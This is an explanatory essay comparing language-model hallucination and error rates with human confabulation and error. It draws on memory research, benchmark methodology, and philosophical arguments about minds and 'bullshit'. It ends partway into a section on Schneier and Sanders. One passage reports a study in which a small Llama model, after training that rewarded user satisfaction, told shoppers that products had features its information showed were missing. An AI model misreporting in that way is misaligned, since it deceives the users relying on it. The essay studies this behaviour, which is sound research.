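# Comparing the error rates of language models and people

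## Hallucinations, errors and human baselines: what the terms mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue almost any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Their answers read fluently whether or not they are true. When a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact, researchers usually call it a hallucination. People also state falsehoods in good faith, and psychiatrists wrote about this long before computers existed.

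*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of machine hallucination. The researchers asked three chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek's chatbot gave another title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and all three years were wrong (the dissertation dates from 2001), but any of the titles could pass for a real thesis in machine learning.

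The human example is a student at Emory University. The morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, first-year students there wrote down how they had heard the news, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What Are Flashbulb Memories?* The psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch followed up with them later, and their *Phantom flashbulbs* (1992) compares two accounts by a student called RT. In the first, some people walked into her religion class and started talking about the explosion. In the second, from the fall of 1988, she was sitting in her dorm room with her roommate when a news flash came on the television, and she then went upstairs to talk to a friend and phoned her parents. She gave the highest confidence rating to her 1988 memory of where she had been, who was with her and how she heard. The first account is much more likely to be correct, and nothing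 suggests that RT was lying.

### Confabulation in people

Psychologists call this confabulation. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes it as telling a story that the relevant evidence does not support while sincerely believing it. The word comes from medicine. Bortolotti gives the case of Henry, a man with memory loss after damage to the front of his brain, who said he had been married for four months when he had been married for thirty years. When asked how he had four children after four months, he said they were adopted, which was also false.

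Such stories are usually less odd than Henry's. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that most are plausible enough to pass for real memories, and retells the case of a patient called MG. While waiting for a scan, MG told the radiologist that he had only come to the hospital to bring in a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems of his own. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

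Healthy people confabulate too. In a well-known experiment that Bortolotti discusses, Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People strongly favored the pair furthest to the right, but when asked why, they talked about softness or color and never about position. Bortolotti allows for a more charitable reading, in which the position may have made one pair look brighter and people then accurately reported a false impression.

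There is no single human rate of confabulation to compare with a model's rate of hallucination, because the measured rate depends heavily on how the researcher asks. In *Crashing Memory 2.0*, Patihis and Loftus (2016) told 202 students that film existed of United Flight 93 hitting the ground on 11 September 2001. No such film exists. On a computer questionnaire, 33% said they had seen it and gave at least one false detail. In a more careful face-to-face interview about forty minutes later, only 13% described a detailed false memory. In an earlier experiment, Smeets and colleagues asked Dutch participants neutrally whether they remembered if there was a film of the politician Pim Fortuyn's assassination, and 27% said they had seen one and 6% supplied false details. When the question was worded as if the film existed, the figures were 63% and 33%. In a later study, the same group told participants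 afterwards that there was no film. Most then said they had misunderstood the question, but 10% still said they had remembered it.

### What counts as a hallucination

A workable definition of hallucination is a plausible statement, false or unsupported, that a language model presents as true. Researchers disagree about the "false or unsupported" part. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases, found 333 papers and other records that defined the term, and concluded that no consistent definition exists. In computer vision around 2000, the word had a fairly positive meaning and described software that filled in missing detail in a low-resolution picture.

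In machine translation and summarization, a hallucination is anything in the output that the source document does not support, even if it is true. If a news article never mentions when a company began and the summary adds the correct year, a strict grader counts the year as a hallucination. Once chatbots began answering questions without a source document, many researchers instead asked whether the statement was false about the world. Others emphasize how confident the statement sounds. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, write of "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", which excludes a wrong answer that the model hedges properly.

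*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows how definitions of hallucination can conflict. A model might be given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asked where he lives. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, someone who studies summaries may call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering may call it correct.

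Plenty of cases fall under every definition. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a defense lawyer $5,000 over a murder appeal that contained invented police testimony from invented witnesses, as Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reported for Reuters. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT to summarize the trial. The witnesses were in neither the trial record nor the world. (The court punished the human error in the affair, which was failing to check.)

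Liu and colleagues want anyone who reports hallucinations to state in advance which source determines what is true, how much of that source the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A model then hallucinates when it makes at least one claim that is false by those rules. This is useful, and it makes the Holmes case easy to settle either way, but it does not fully cover the older usage. Researchers on summarization have long counted claims that are neither supported nor contradicted by the chosen source as hallucinations, whereas under these rules such claims are "unknown".

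Writers also disagree about the word "hallucination". In a person, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a chatbot that gets a date wrong is not perceiving anything. Some psychiatrists add that the metaphor is unkind to people who do hallucinate. For these reasons some writers prefer "confabulation". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, quote two of them. Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica says that people and chatbots both fill a gap with something plausible, and the psychologist Gregg Henriques stresses that the content is false but not intended to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reject this word as well. They argue that researchers use it in several senses, and that the sense closest to Edwards's is seeming to remember an episode from one's own past, and a chatbot has no such past.

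Their objection is strong if the word is meant to explain how the error arises. It matters less if the word only describes the output, since RT's account and the three dissertation titles do look alike to an observer. Keeping "hallucination" for models and "confabulation" for people has the advantage of leaving open whether the two are the same kind of failure.

### Hallucination is one kind of error

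A model can be wrong without hallucinating. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent (a model that can operate software) told to press "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent reports that it is pressing Submit, it has hallucinated a button. If it identifies both buttons correctly but then presses Cancel, it has planned badly. If it starts filling in another form, it has failed to follow the instruction.

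Omission means leaving out something that the task required. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, divides memory errors into forgetting real events and remembering events that never happened. This division also applies to machines. A summary of a patient's notes that omits a penicillin allergy may contain no false statements, but it could do far more harm than one with a wrong date.

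These categories sometimes overlap. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials the model answered 2 or 3. They class this as a hallucination because the answer contradicts the user's prompt. It could equally be classed as a reasoning error, since the model miscounted.

Hallucinations are only some of the errors a model can make, so a low hallucination rate does not guarantee good work. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a quiz of factual questions that models may decline to answer. In an earlier snapshot of its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, with 67% of questions right. The current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), also has different models in first place for hallucination rate and accuracy.

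Artificial Analysis calculates the hallucination rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model can therefore score 1% while answering very few questions correctly, provided that it declines nearly all the others. A model can also have a high rate while answering most questions correctly. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the other 30 wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 100%. A second model gets 20 right and 40 wrong and declines 40, so its rate is 50%. The first model has the worse rate, but it made fewer false statements (30 against 40) and answered far more questions correctly.

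### Error rates, baselines and reliability

An error rate is the share of attempts, answers or claims that are wrong, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which of these was counted. If three of 20 answers are wrong, the error rate is 15% of answers. If every answer contains ten claims and each wrong answer has one false claim, the error rate is 1.5% of claims. Published figures can also change for less obvious reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its GPT-6 Astra announcement from 4.2% to 2% between 2:23 and 5:20 on the afternoon it was published, and the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes.

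Marking an answer wrong requires an answer key, the set of answers that count as correct. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) built one for 827 Arabic questions, with a source verifying each answer. They kept mainly questions that models had consistently got wrong, so error rates on their test don't measure how often a model errs on ordinary Arabic questions.

Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know". It avoids a false statement but leaves the task undone. If an agent reports that it cannot find the Submit button, it has said nothing false, but the payment still has not gone through. Abstaining sensibly depends on calibration, which is how closely a person's or model's confidence matches how often they are right. When well-calibrated people say they are 90% sure, they are right about nine times in ten. RT gave the highest possible confidence rating to a memory that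 was almost certainly false. That is an example of confidence failing to match accuracy, although one memory is too few to measure anyone's calibration.

A human baseline is the measured score of a group of people on a task, used for comparison with a model's score. Artificial Analysis reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, experts with doctorates have an accuracy of 65%, and skilled people from outside the field with web access have an accuracy of 34%. The choice of group therefore affects the comparison, since a model that scores 50% does better than the non-experts but worse than the experts.

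All of these are averages, but by reliability engineers usually mean something stricter, which is getting the same good result every time. Suppose one system always gets the same nine questions out of ten right, and another has a 90% chance of getting each question right on each attempt. Their average accuracy is equal, but a user can learn to avoid the one question the first system gets wrong, while the second gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Kalai and colleagues saw this kind of instability when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, in July, June and January, though his birthday is in the autumn. RT also gave two different answers to one question, but nearly three years apart.

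Kalai and colleagues argue that models produce such dates because training on text rewards plausible continuations, and a birthday follows no pattern that a model could learn from other birthdays, so a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one. Later training could teach a model to hold back, but many of the tests that developers try to do well on give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can only help, which is also why students bluff in written exams.

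People confabulate, forget and guess, so the fact that chatbots hallucinate does not show that they are less reliable than people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that models may hallucinate less often than people do, but asserting this is not enough to show that models are more reliable. What evidence would show which is more reliable, and for what kinds of work?

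## The view that error rates across tasks are the right comparison

One way to answer is to count mistakes. If people and models both get things wrong, the useful thing to know is how often each does so on the work that someone wants done. Defenders of this view tend to give only part of the argument, usually in a quick reply to a complaint about chatbots. In full it has three premises and a conclusion:

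1. No agent is free of error. People get things wrong, and so do models.
2. The existence of one kind of error does not fix the total. Knowing that a model sometimes hallucinates does not tell anyone how often it is wrong overall.
3. Anyone choosing between a person and a model needs the expected errors of each.
4. So the comparison should run over the tasks in question, and it should count every error on both sides.

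Expected errors are the errors that someone should predict before the work starts. For one kind of task, the figure is the error rate multiplied by the number of items. For a mixed job, it is the sum of those products. Suppose a company has 1,000 invoices to enter in a database, 900 of them printed and 100 handwritten. Its clerk gets 3% of the printed ones and 4% of the handwritten ones wrong, always by mistyping or skipping something, which makes 27 + 4 = 31 expected errors. A model gets 2% of the printed ones and 8% of the handwritten ones wrong, and some of its errors are invented suppliers. That makes 18 + 8 = 26. Only the model hallucinates, yet the clerk makes more mistakes. (With 300 handwritten invoices instead of 100, the clerk would come out ahead, and people who think reliability can only be compared task by task start from that kind of reversal.)

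### Where the critics object

Almost everybody accepts the first premise, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has defended the models by saying that people confabulate all the time. Marcus's answer, which appears in downes.ca's *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, grants that people make errors but holds that their errors are very different from the models'. He therefore disputes the third premise, at least if "expected errors" means a count. If the errors differ in kind, a count leaves out something the person choosing needs to know.

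Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, objects at the same point. She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, that the real danger is a model's blind spots, and that users should judge its answers with catastrophic errors in mind. A wrong date and a missed emergency each add one error to a plain count. Defenders of counting can reply that each error should be weighted by the harm it does, but two people who agree on every count may then disagree about which worker is more reliable because they weigh the harms differently.

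In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus also argues against the second premise. He says that a language model produces everything, true or false, by the same process of reconstructing likely words, and never checks its facts. On this account, a hallucination is a symptom of how the model produces all its answers, so it counts against the correct ones too.

This argument has some merit. If a witness turns out to have invented one detail, a jury reasonably trusts the rest of the testimony less. But the argument is only a reason to lower one's estimate of the model's accuracy, and it doesn't establish by how much. A process with no fact-checking could still be right 99 times in 100 about capital cities and almost never right about the birthdays of private individuals, so its accuracy has to be measured. The claim that models never check anything is also out of date. OpenAI had connected ChatGPT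 to web search by August 2025 so that it could check facts, according to New Kerala's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*.

Critics who want comparisons made task by task can accept all three premises. They reject one reading of the conclusion, that averaging error rates over many tasks can show whether models or people are more reliable in general.

### Amodei's claim and the missing data

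The best-known statement of the view comes from Dario Amodei. In May 2025, he told journalists at Code with Claude, Anthropic's first developer conference, that the comparison depends on how you measure it, but he suspected that models probably "hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". TechCrunch reported the remark, and Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reprints it.

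Amodei hedged this remark. According to Dataconomy's *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (2025), he made it while explaining why hallucination need not prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with human-level intelligence or beyond. In support, he argued that people in politics and the media make mistakes too, according to Madhyamam's *AI hallucinates less than humans despite persistent challenges*. He conceded that the confidence with which models state falsehoods is a problem.

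People in politics and the media make mistakes, which supports the first premise and is a good reason not to demand perfection from a model. But it doesn't support the claim that models hallucinate less than people, which requires an error rate for each. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* points out that the claim is hard to confirm because most hallucination tests compare models only with other models. It also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed a contrary view that same week.

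The second premise is a problem for Amodei too, because his claim covers only hallucinations. A model that rarely hallucinates can still make many other errors. It can also keep hallucinations rare by declining to answer, as MiniCPM5-1B did on Artificial Analysis's quiz.

Business Today also attributes a stronger claim to Amodei. It says he cited internal tests in which Claude models answered verifiable factual questions more accurately than human participants, and that Claude 3.5 had beaten people on structured quizzes. Such tests would be the right kind of evidence, but the article does not say who the participants were, how many questions they answered, whether they could look things up, or what the scores were. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results.

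It is also doubtful that Amodei said this at VivaTech 2025, the Paris technology fair where Business Today places the remarks. The article is dated 26 May, but the fair ran from 11 to 14 June, according to the organizers' announcement (VivaTech, 2025), which named Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, as the company's speaker. Amodei may have said something similar on another occasion, but until someone produces the data, the quizzes provide no further evidence for his original suspicion.

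Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, was more cautious that summer, telling The Verge that people should treat the chatbot as a second opinion. Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source* reports that GPT-5, then the company's new model, still gave incorrect answers about 10% of the time. Turley said OpenAI would keep telling users to double-check until its models were "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains".

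Turley accepts that the comparison with people is the one that matters, but he uses the highest human standard, requiring a model to match specialists in every field. No person would pass this test, since a good cardiologist is less reliable than an accountant on tax. The test makes more sense as a rule for when users can stop checking a model's answers, because they often can't tell which domains it is weak in. It would be a poor rule for deciding who should do a particular job.

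Turley's 10% figure for GPT-5 also has no human error rate beside it. Experts answering the same questions might have got 15% wrong or 5% wrong, so the figure doesn't show whether GPT-5 did better or worse than they would have. In the OpenAI post announcing their research, Kalai and colleagues likewise compare GPT-5 with earlier models, reporting that it hallucinates significantly less but has not stopped. A developer needs that comparison to see whether its training is working, but someone deciding whether to give a job to a person or a model needs to compare the model's error rate with a person's.

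### Arguments about intelligence and minds

Two recent defenses of language models use the first two premises for another purpose, and readers can easily mistake them for arguments about reliability. The first is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in Nature by four academics at the University of California San Diego. They argue that current language models have general intelligence, by which they mean strong performance across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

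Johnson, writing for Chen and colleagues' university, summarizes their reply to the objection that models hallucinate. People have false memories and cognitive biases, and still make important contributions. If such errors do not show that a person lacks intelligence, they should not show that a machine lacks it. Chen and colleagues also say that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either. In their view, companies that demand perfect reliability before calling something AGI ask for more than anyone asks of an individual person.

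This works well as a reply about intelligence, since a mathematician who misremembers dates is still intelligent. But the argument depends only on people and models both making errors, however many. It would work equally well if models made ten times as many mistakes as people, provided that the models still did enough things well.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, rejects the commentary's method of judging intelligence by output. He writes that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but that saying it does know the law requires a further inference. He makes an exception for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, and notes that human programmers make errors too.

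Salvaggio's objection is weaker against a comparison of error rates than against a claim about intelligence. Someone who needs a contract checked can count the mistakes that a model and a lawyer make without deciding whether the model knows any law. The objection is stronger where nobody can say what a correct output would be, because the third premise cannot be applied there. His examples are consoling a lonely person and writing about police brutality, where the value of the words depends partly on who says or writes them.

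Another reply to the commentary is *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, published on Marcus's site. In it, Marcus objects that success on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to score models, does not entail general intelligence, because a benchmark measures specific abilities under controlled conditions. The same caution applies to error rates, since a low rate on an exam predicts a low rate at work only if the work resembles the exam.

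The second, much longer defense comes from the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025). Their book *Going Whole Hog* argues that ChatGPT understands language and has beliefs, goals and the rest of a mind. One chapter deals with the many published examples of models failing badly. For instance, when asked for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot, ChatGPT 3.5 replied that a Dave Yeates had walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. When Cappelen and Dever then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, it said no and explained why.

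Cappelen and Dever call the usual reasoning from such cases the "simple argument from failure". A model at first appears to understand questions, make plans or reason. Researchers then look at a wider range of its behavior and find failures that a system with those abilities should not produce. The conclusion is that the first appearance was an illusion and the model never had the abilities.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the same reasoning would imply that people don't have minds. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up, and sometimes answer a question about state capitals by saying that they flew in a helicopter yesterday. Adults hold incoherent beliefs and fall for well-known biases. Nobody concludes that children or adults have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever do allow that too much failure can rule out having a mind, just as a runner who never finishes a mile in under ten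 minutes can't be of Olympic standard. But they say that any threshold for having a mind must be one that human beings meet.

The "Below the Bar" version of the argument is about how often models fail. Catastrophic failures and failures on strangely easy tasks are separate objections. The claim is that models score lower than people whom we credit with understanding, even children. There was evidence for this. Valmeekam and colleagues asked for step-by-step plans to rearrange colored blocks, and GPT-3 produced a workable plan 1% of the time, compared with 78% for people. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% when the question gave the mother's name and asked for her child's.

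The first of Cappelen and Dever's two replies is that the charge depends on facts that change. They found that ChatGPT 3.5 handled simple block puzzles much better than GPT-3 had, though their trials were informal. Human error rates are also not always known. People, like models, may find it harder to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise, than to name Tom Cruise's mother, but finding out how much harder would take a study. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, so this reply is stronger now than when they wrote it.

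The other reply is that an eight-year-old has no single success rate at planning. The child will nearly always succeed at tasks like planning how to eat a candy bar, and nearly always fail at tasks that are hard enough. If a model must match the child on every possible task, it will fail, but so will adults, because children sometimes beat them at something. If only some tasks count, the critic has to say which ones and why.

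This is a good reply, but it applies to both sides. If a child's success rate at planning is undefined until someone picks the tasks, so are the error rates of people and models. Anyone who says that models make fewer errors than people also has to name the tasks and defend the choice.

Cappelen and Dever argue for machine minds, and they say that a mind could be full of misinformation and still be a mind. Their favorite comparison is with an eight-year-old, who has beliefs, plans and a rich inner life but can't be trusted to do a company's accounts. A conclusion about reliability would also require a list of tasks that resemble the work in question, scores for people and models on those tasks under comparable conditions, and a rule for how much each error matters. Cappelen and Dever offer none of these, and their argument doesn't need them.

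### How unfair tests distort the comparison

Comparing error rates is only useful if the errors are counted fairly, and philosophers have described several ways in which tests can favor people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls one of them "anthropofabulation". People define an ability by the way humans exercise it, and they also overestimate how well humans do. They then score an animal or a machine against a standard that real people would not meet.

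Buckner gives an example from research comparing chimpanzees with human children. In some experiments, the children sat in a caregiver's lap and interacted with a member of their own species, while the chimpanzees faced human strangers through Plexiglas. When the children did better, researchers could credit a superior human mind and overlook the different conditions. Anthropofabulation, an inflated view of human thought, encourages this because it implies that a child's performance could not depend on anything so trivial.

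He finds a similar mismatch in tests of programs that classify images. Some programs confidently labeled meaningless patterns as everyday objects, a mistake that seemed very unlike human error. But the programs had to pick a label from a list, while a person can normally say that a picture shows nothing in particular. Zhou and Firestone showed people the same patterns and asked them to choose, from a list of labels, the one they thought the program had picked. People guessed with high accuracy. Part of the apparent gap between human and machine vision came from letting people, but not programs, decline to answer.

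The exaggerated picture of people also affects the explanations critics demand of neural networks. They often complain that nobody can get a true account of why a network gave a particular output. Buckner replies with experiments on choice blindness, in which people pick one of two options and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Most people then explain why they chose the option they were handed, often without noticing the switch. The shoppers who praised the softness of identical stockings did something similar.

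Buckner wrote about image classifiers and game-playing programs and deliberately left language out of his argument, though he remarks that the same biases occur there. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) discuss language models directly in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. They rely on a distinction between competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Auxiliary factors are those that lower performance without being part of the competence under test, such as panic during an exam in a student who knows the material.

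Their clearest example for models involves nested sentences, such as "The dog that the boys that the teacher likes feed barks." To choose between "feed" and "feeds", a reader has to match the verb with "boys" and ignore the two singular nouns. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this general type. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he gave the models a prompt with a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

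Millière and Rathkopf describe two other kinds of auxiliary factor in models. One is a limit on how much computation a model can do before it answers. The same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out intermediate steps. The other is interference inside the model. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 makes 2) and found that a network could learn a general method but still give wrong answers for a while, because answers it had memorized earlier interfered with it.

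All this matters more for deciding what models are capable of than for deciding whether to give a job to a model or a person, because an employer pays for performance. If a model misreads contracts when it isn't given examples, and the firm's lawyers never give it any, the firm ends up with misread contracts. Likewise, patients bear the consequences of a nurse's mistakes at the end of a night shift, even though those mistakes may be weak evidence about the nurse's competence.

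A comparison of reliability should remove an auxiliary factor only when the factor is part of the test but not of the work. A dispute that Millière and Rathkopf discuss shows how this might apply. Webb and colleagues reported that models did as well as people on puzzles about patterns in strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet used in the puzzles, and the models' scores dropped. Webb's group answered that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they have a tool for running code. That is a fair defense if the question is whether models can reason by analogy, but if the question is how often they will be wrong at work, it depends on whether the product people use includes the tool.

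Correcting for unfair tests can raise or lower the human score, too. Buckner's remedy for an inflated picture of people is to measure them, and they may score well. A defender of models can also underrate people by treating the worst examples of human memory as typical. Patihis and Loftus found that the measured rate of false memories depends on how researchers ask, so anyone who wants to make people look good or bad can select figures that do so.

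### When a hallucination rate settles the matter

The argument does show that it doesn't follow from a language model's hallucinating that the model is unreliable. If it did follow, people would be unreliable too, because they confabulate, and calling both unreliable would not help anyone choose between them.

A more careful critic could still use hallucinations to argue that a model makes more errors than people, by giving the hallucination rate. A model's total error rate is at least as high as its rate of any one kind of error. Suppose that people get 10% of the answers wrong on some task, counting every kind of mistake, and that a model hallucinates in 15% of its answers to the same questions. The model then makes more errors than people do, however few other mistakes it makes. If it hallucinates in only 4% of its answers, the rate doesn't show which makes more errors, because the model's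 other mistakes could bring its total to 5% or to 30%.

This works only if the rate is a share of all answers. The rate that Artificial Analysis publishes leaves out correct answers, so a critic who used it as a lower bound could be badly wrong.

Showing that models err less than people requires the total number of errors each makes on the same tasks, which is more evidence than the critic's claim needs. A low hallucination rate isn't enough, because models' other errors could still outnumber people's errors. Examples of human folly aren't enough either, however many there are. Amodei gave neither total with his remark, and the philosophers were arguing about something else.

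## The view that machine errors differ in kind from human errors

Suppose a clerk and a language model each assess 1,000 insurance claims, and each gets 50 wrong. Forty of the clerk's mistakes are in a batch of 100 flood claims, which the clerk rarely handles and has marked "please check". The model's mistakes could be in any of its claims, and it has marked none for checking. A supervisor with time to review 100 claims will choose the flood claims and correct 40 of the clerk's errors, leaving 10. If the supervisor reviews 100 of the model's claims, they will find about five errors, leaving about 45.

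The mistakes can also differ in size. If the clerk at worst overpays a customer by $300 and the model at worst pays $300,000 for a broken window, the firm has another reason to prefer the clerk. And when a customer complains, the firm can call the clerk in and ask what happened. So someone who thinks machine errors differ in kind only has to show that where the errors come from, how bad they are, or who answers for them is a reason to trust a model less than a person with the same score.

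### One process for true and false answers

Marcus argues that human and machine errors have different causes. People say false things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. He writes that models don't lie, because they have no egos or financial interests, but make errors because they can't distinguish truth from falsehood, have no reliable reasoning process to guarantee their inferences, and can't check their own work. He adds that perfect training data would not prevent these errors, because the process that lets a model generalize also makes it hallucinate. A model that can write a sensible sentence about a scholar who rarely appears in its training data can also write sensible but false things about that scholar, such as the invented dissertation titles.

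The criticism that language models don't check facts has weakened most, now that chatbots can search the web. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, describes a chatbot doing a form of fact-checking, though the user had to ask for it. The user requested the evidence for and against a photograph being a real picture of a woman called Shirley Slade. The chatbot first found compelling evidence on both sides, then firmly concluded that the photo was a fake.

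The charge about reasoning has weakened too. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate text before answering, so they can abandon a bad start. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) recounts that researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in such models under surprisingly simple conditions, and that models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus himself, writing with Ernest Davis in 2025, said that even very successful scientists might keep such a medal on their CVs all their lives. A model that has won a medal can still get its next inference wrong, as can any human mathematician.

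A model still predicts text at every step, when it writes a search query, interprets the results and reconsiders its answer, so it can go wrong at any of them. I don't think this is as damaging as it sounds, since people also check their work with the brain that made the mistake. A check is useful if it brings in outside information that could contradict the first answer, and a web page or the output of a program can do that. How often they do so in practice has to be measured.

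Alfredo Vannacci also argues from how models work in *AI and the human mind* (Nature, 2026), a reply to Chen and colleagues' case for human-level intelligence. Chen and colleagues judge people and models by what they produce, as if both were black boxes. Vannacci calls this symmetry "fictitious". Nobody fully understands how human minds produce their answers, but engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). In his view, this principle is enough to explain what models do, so there is no need to credit them with understanding.

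This is a weak argument about reliability. Vannacci concedes that a model's complexity makes it hard to retrace how it reached an output. Knowing that a model predicts tokens therefore doesn't help a user judge whether its next answer is right, just as knowing that brains run on electrical signals doesn't help a patient judge whether to believe the doctor.

### The charge of bullshit

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, call what chatbots produce "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of the word. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, like a student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound as if he had.

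"AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes," in *Scientific American*, argues that machine errors differ in kind from human ones. When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his eyesight, which normally represents the world well, has failed, but on this view nothing has failed when ChatGPT invents a court case, because it was only ever producing humanlike text. The article concludes that the chatbot is bullshitting even when what it says is true.

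Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They are sure that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, arguing that it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to sound convincing.

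Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool, gives the best reply in a journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), and a shorter piece for Times Higher Education, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). He argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards the truth in pursuit of some ulterior motive, and a chatbot has no such motive. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, and nobody calls that bullshit. He also argues that something that understands nothing can still track the truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

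The first point is a weak reply to the charge of soft bullshit, which Hicks and colleagues defined so that it needs no motive. An actor's audience also knows it is watching a play, while people who ask a chatbot about a drug dose want information. The compass comparison is a better answer. Hicks and colleagues accept that true sentences may be likelier continuations than false ones, but say this doesn't give a chatbot any intention to convey truths. They may be right, but a compass doesn't need intentions to be useful to hikers, who need to know how far its needle strays from north and near which objects.

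Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that ChatGPT does aim at truth. They reason that most of the people who wrote its training text were trying to say true things. Training then kept the settings that reproduced such text well and weakened the others, much as natural selection gave the heart its purpose of pumping blood. However, developers keep training a model after it has learned to imitate text, and this later training may reward something else. *The Polite Liar* (2025) restates Frankfurt's charge in terms of rewards, arguing that any process rewarded for sounding convincing, whether or not it is accurate, produces "bullshit without bullshitter".

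That version can be tested, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested it. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it internally estimates to be true:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement being true and whether it then asserts the statement (1) or denies it (0). An index near 1 means the model's claims have little to do with its estimates, while an index near 0 means they follow the estimates closely. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because it would have to attend to what it thinks is true in order to claim the opposite.

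Liang and colleagues also had models act as shopping assistants, and controlled what information each assistant had about a feature the customer wanted. They compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When Llama-3-8b had no information about the feature, it told customers that the product had it 20.9% of the time before this training and 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the figure rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

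These models are small by current standards, and their training rewarded pleasing people more exclusively than is usual, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's commercial chatbots. But the experiment is evidence against the blanket claims on both sides. The same model was far less indifferent to truth before the training, so indifference is not simply built into language models. Learning from mostly true text doesn't protect a model from becoming indifferent, either.

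### Where the mistakes fall

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that machine errors differ from human errors in their weirdness, not in their frequency or severity. Their essay, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

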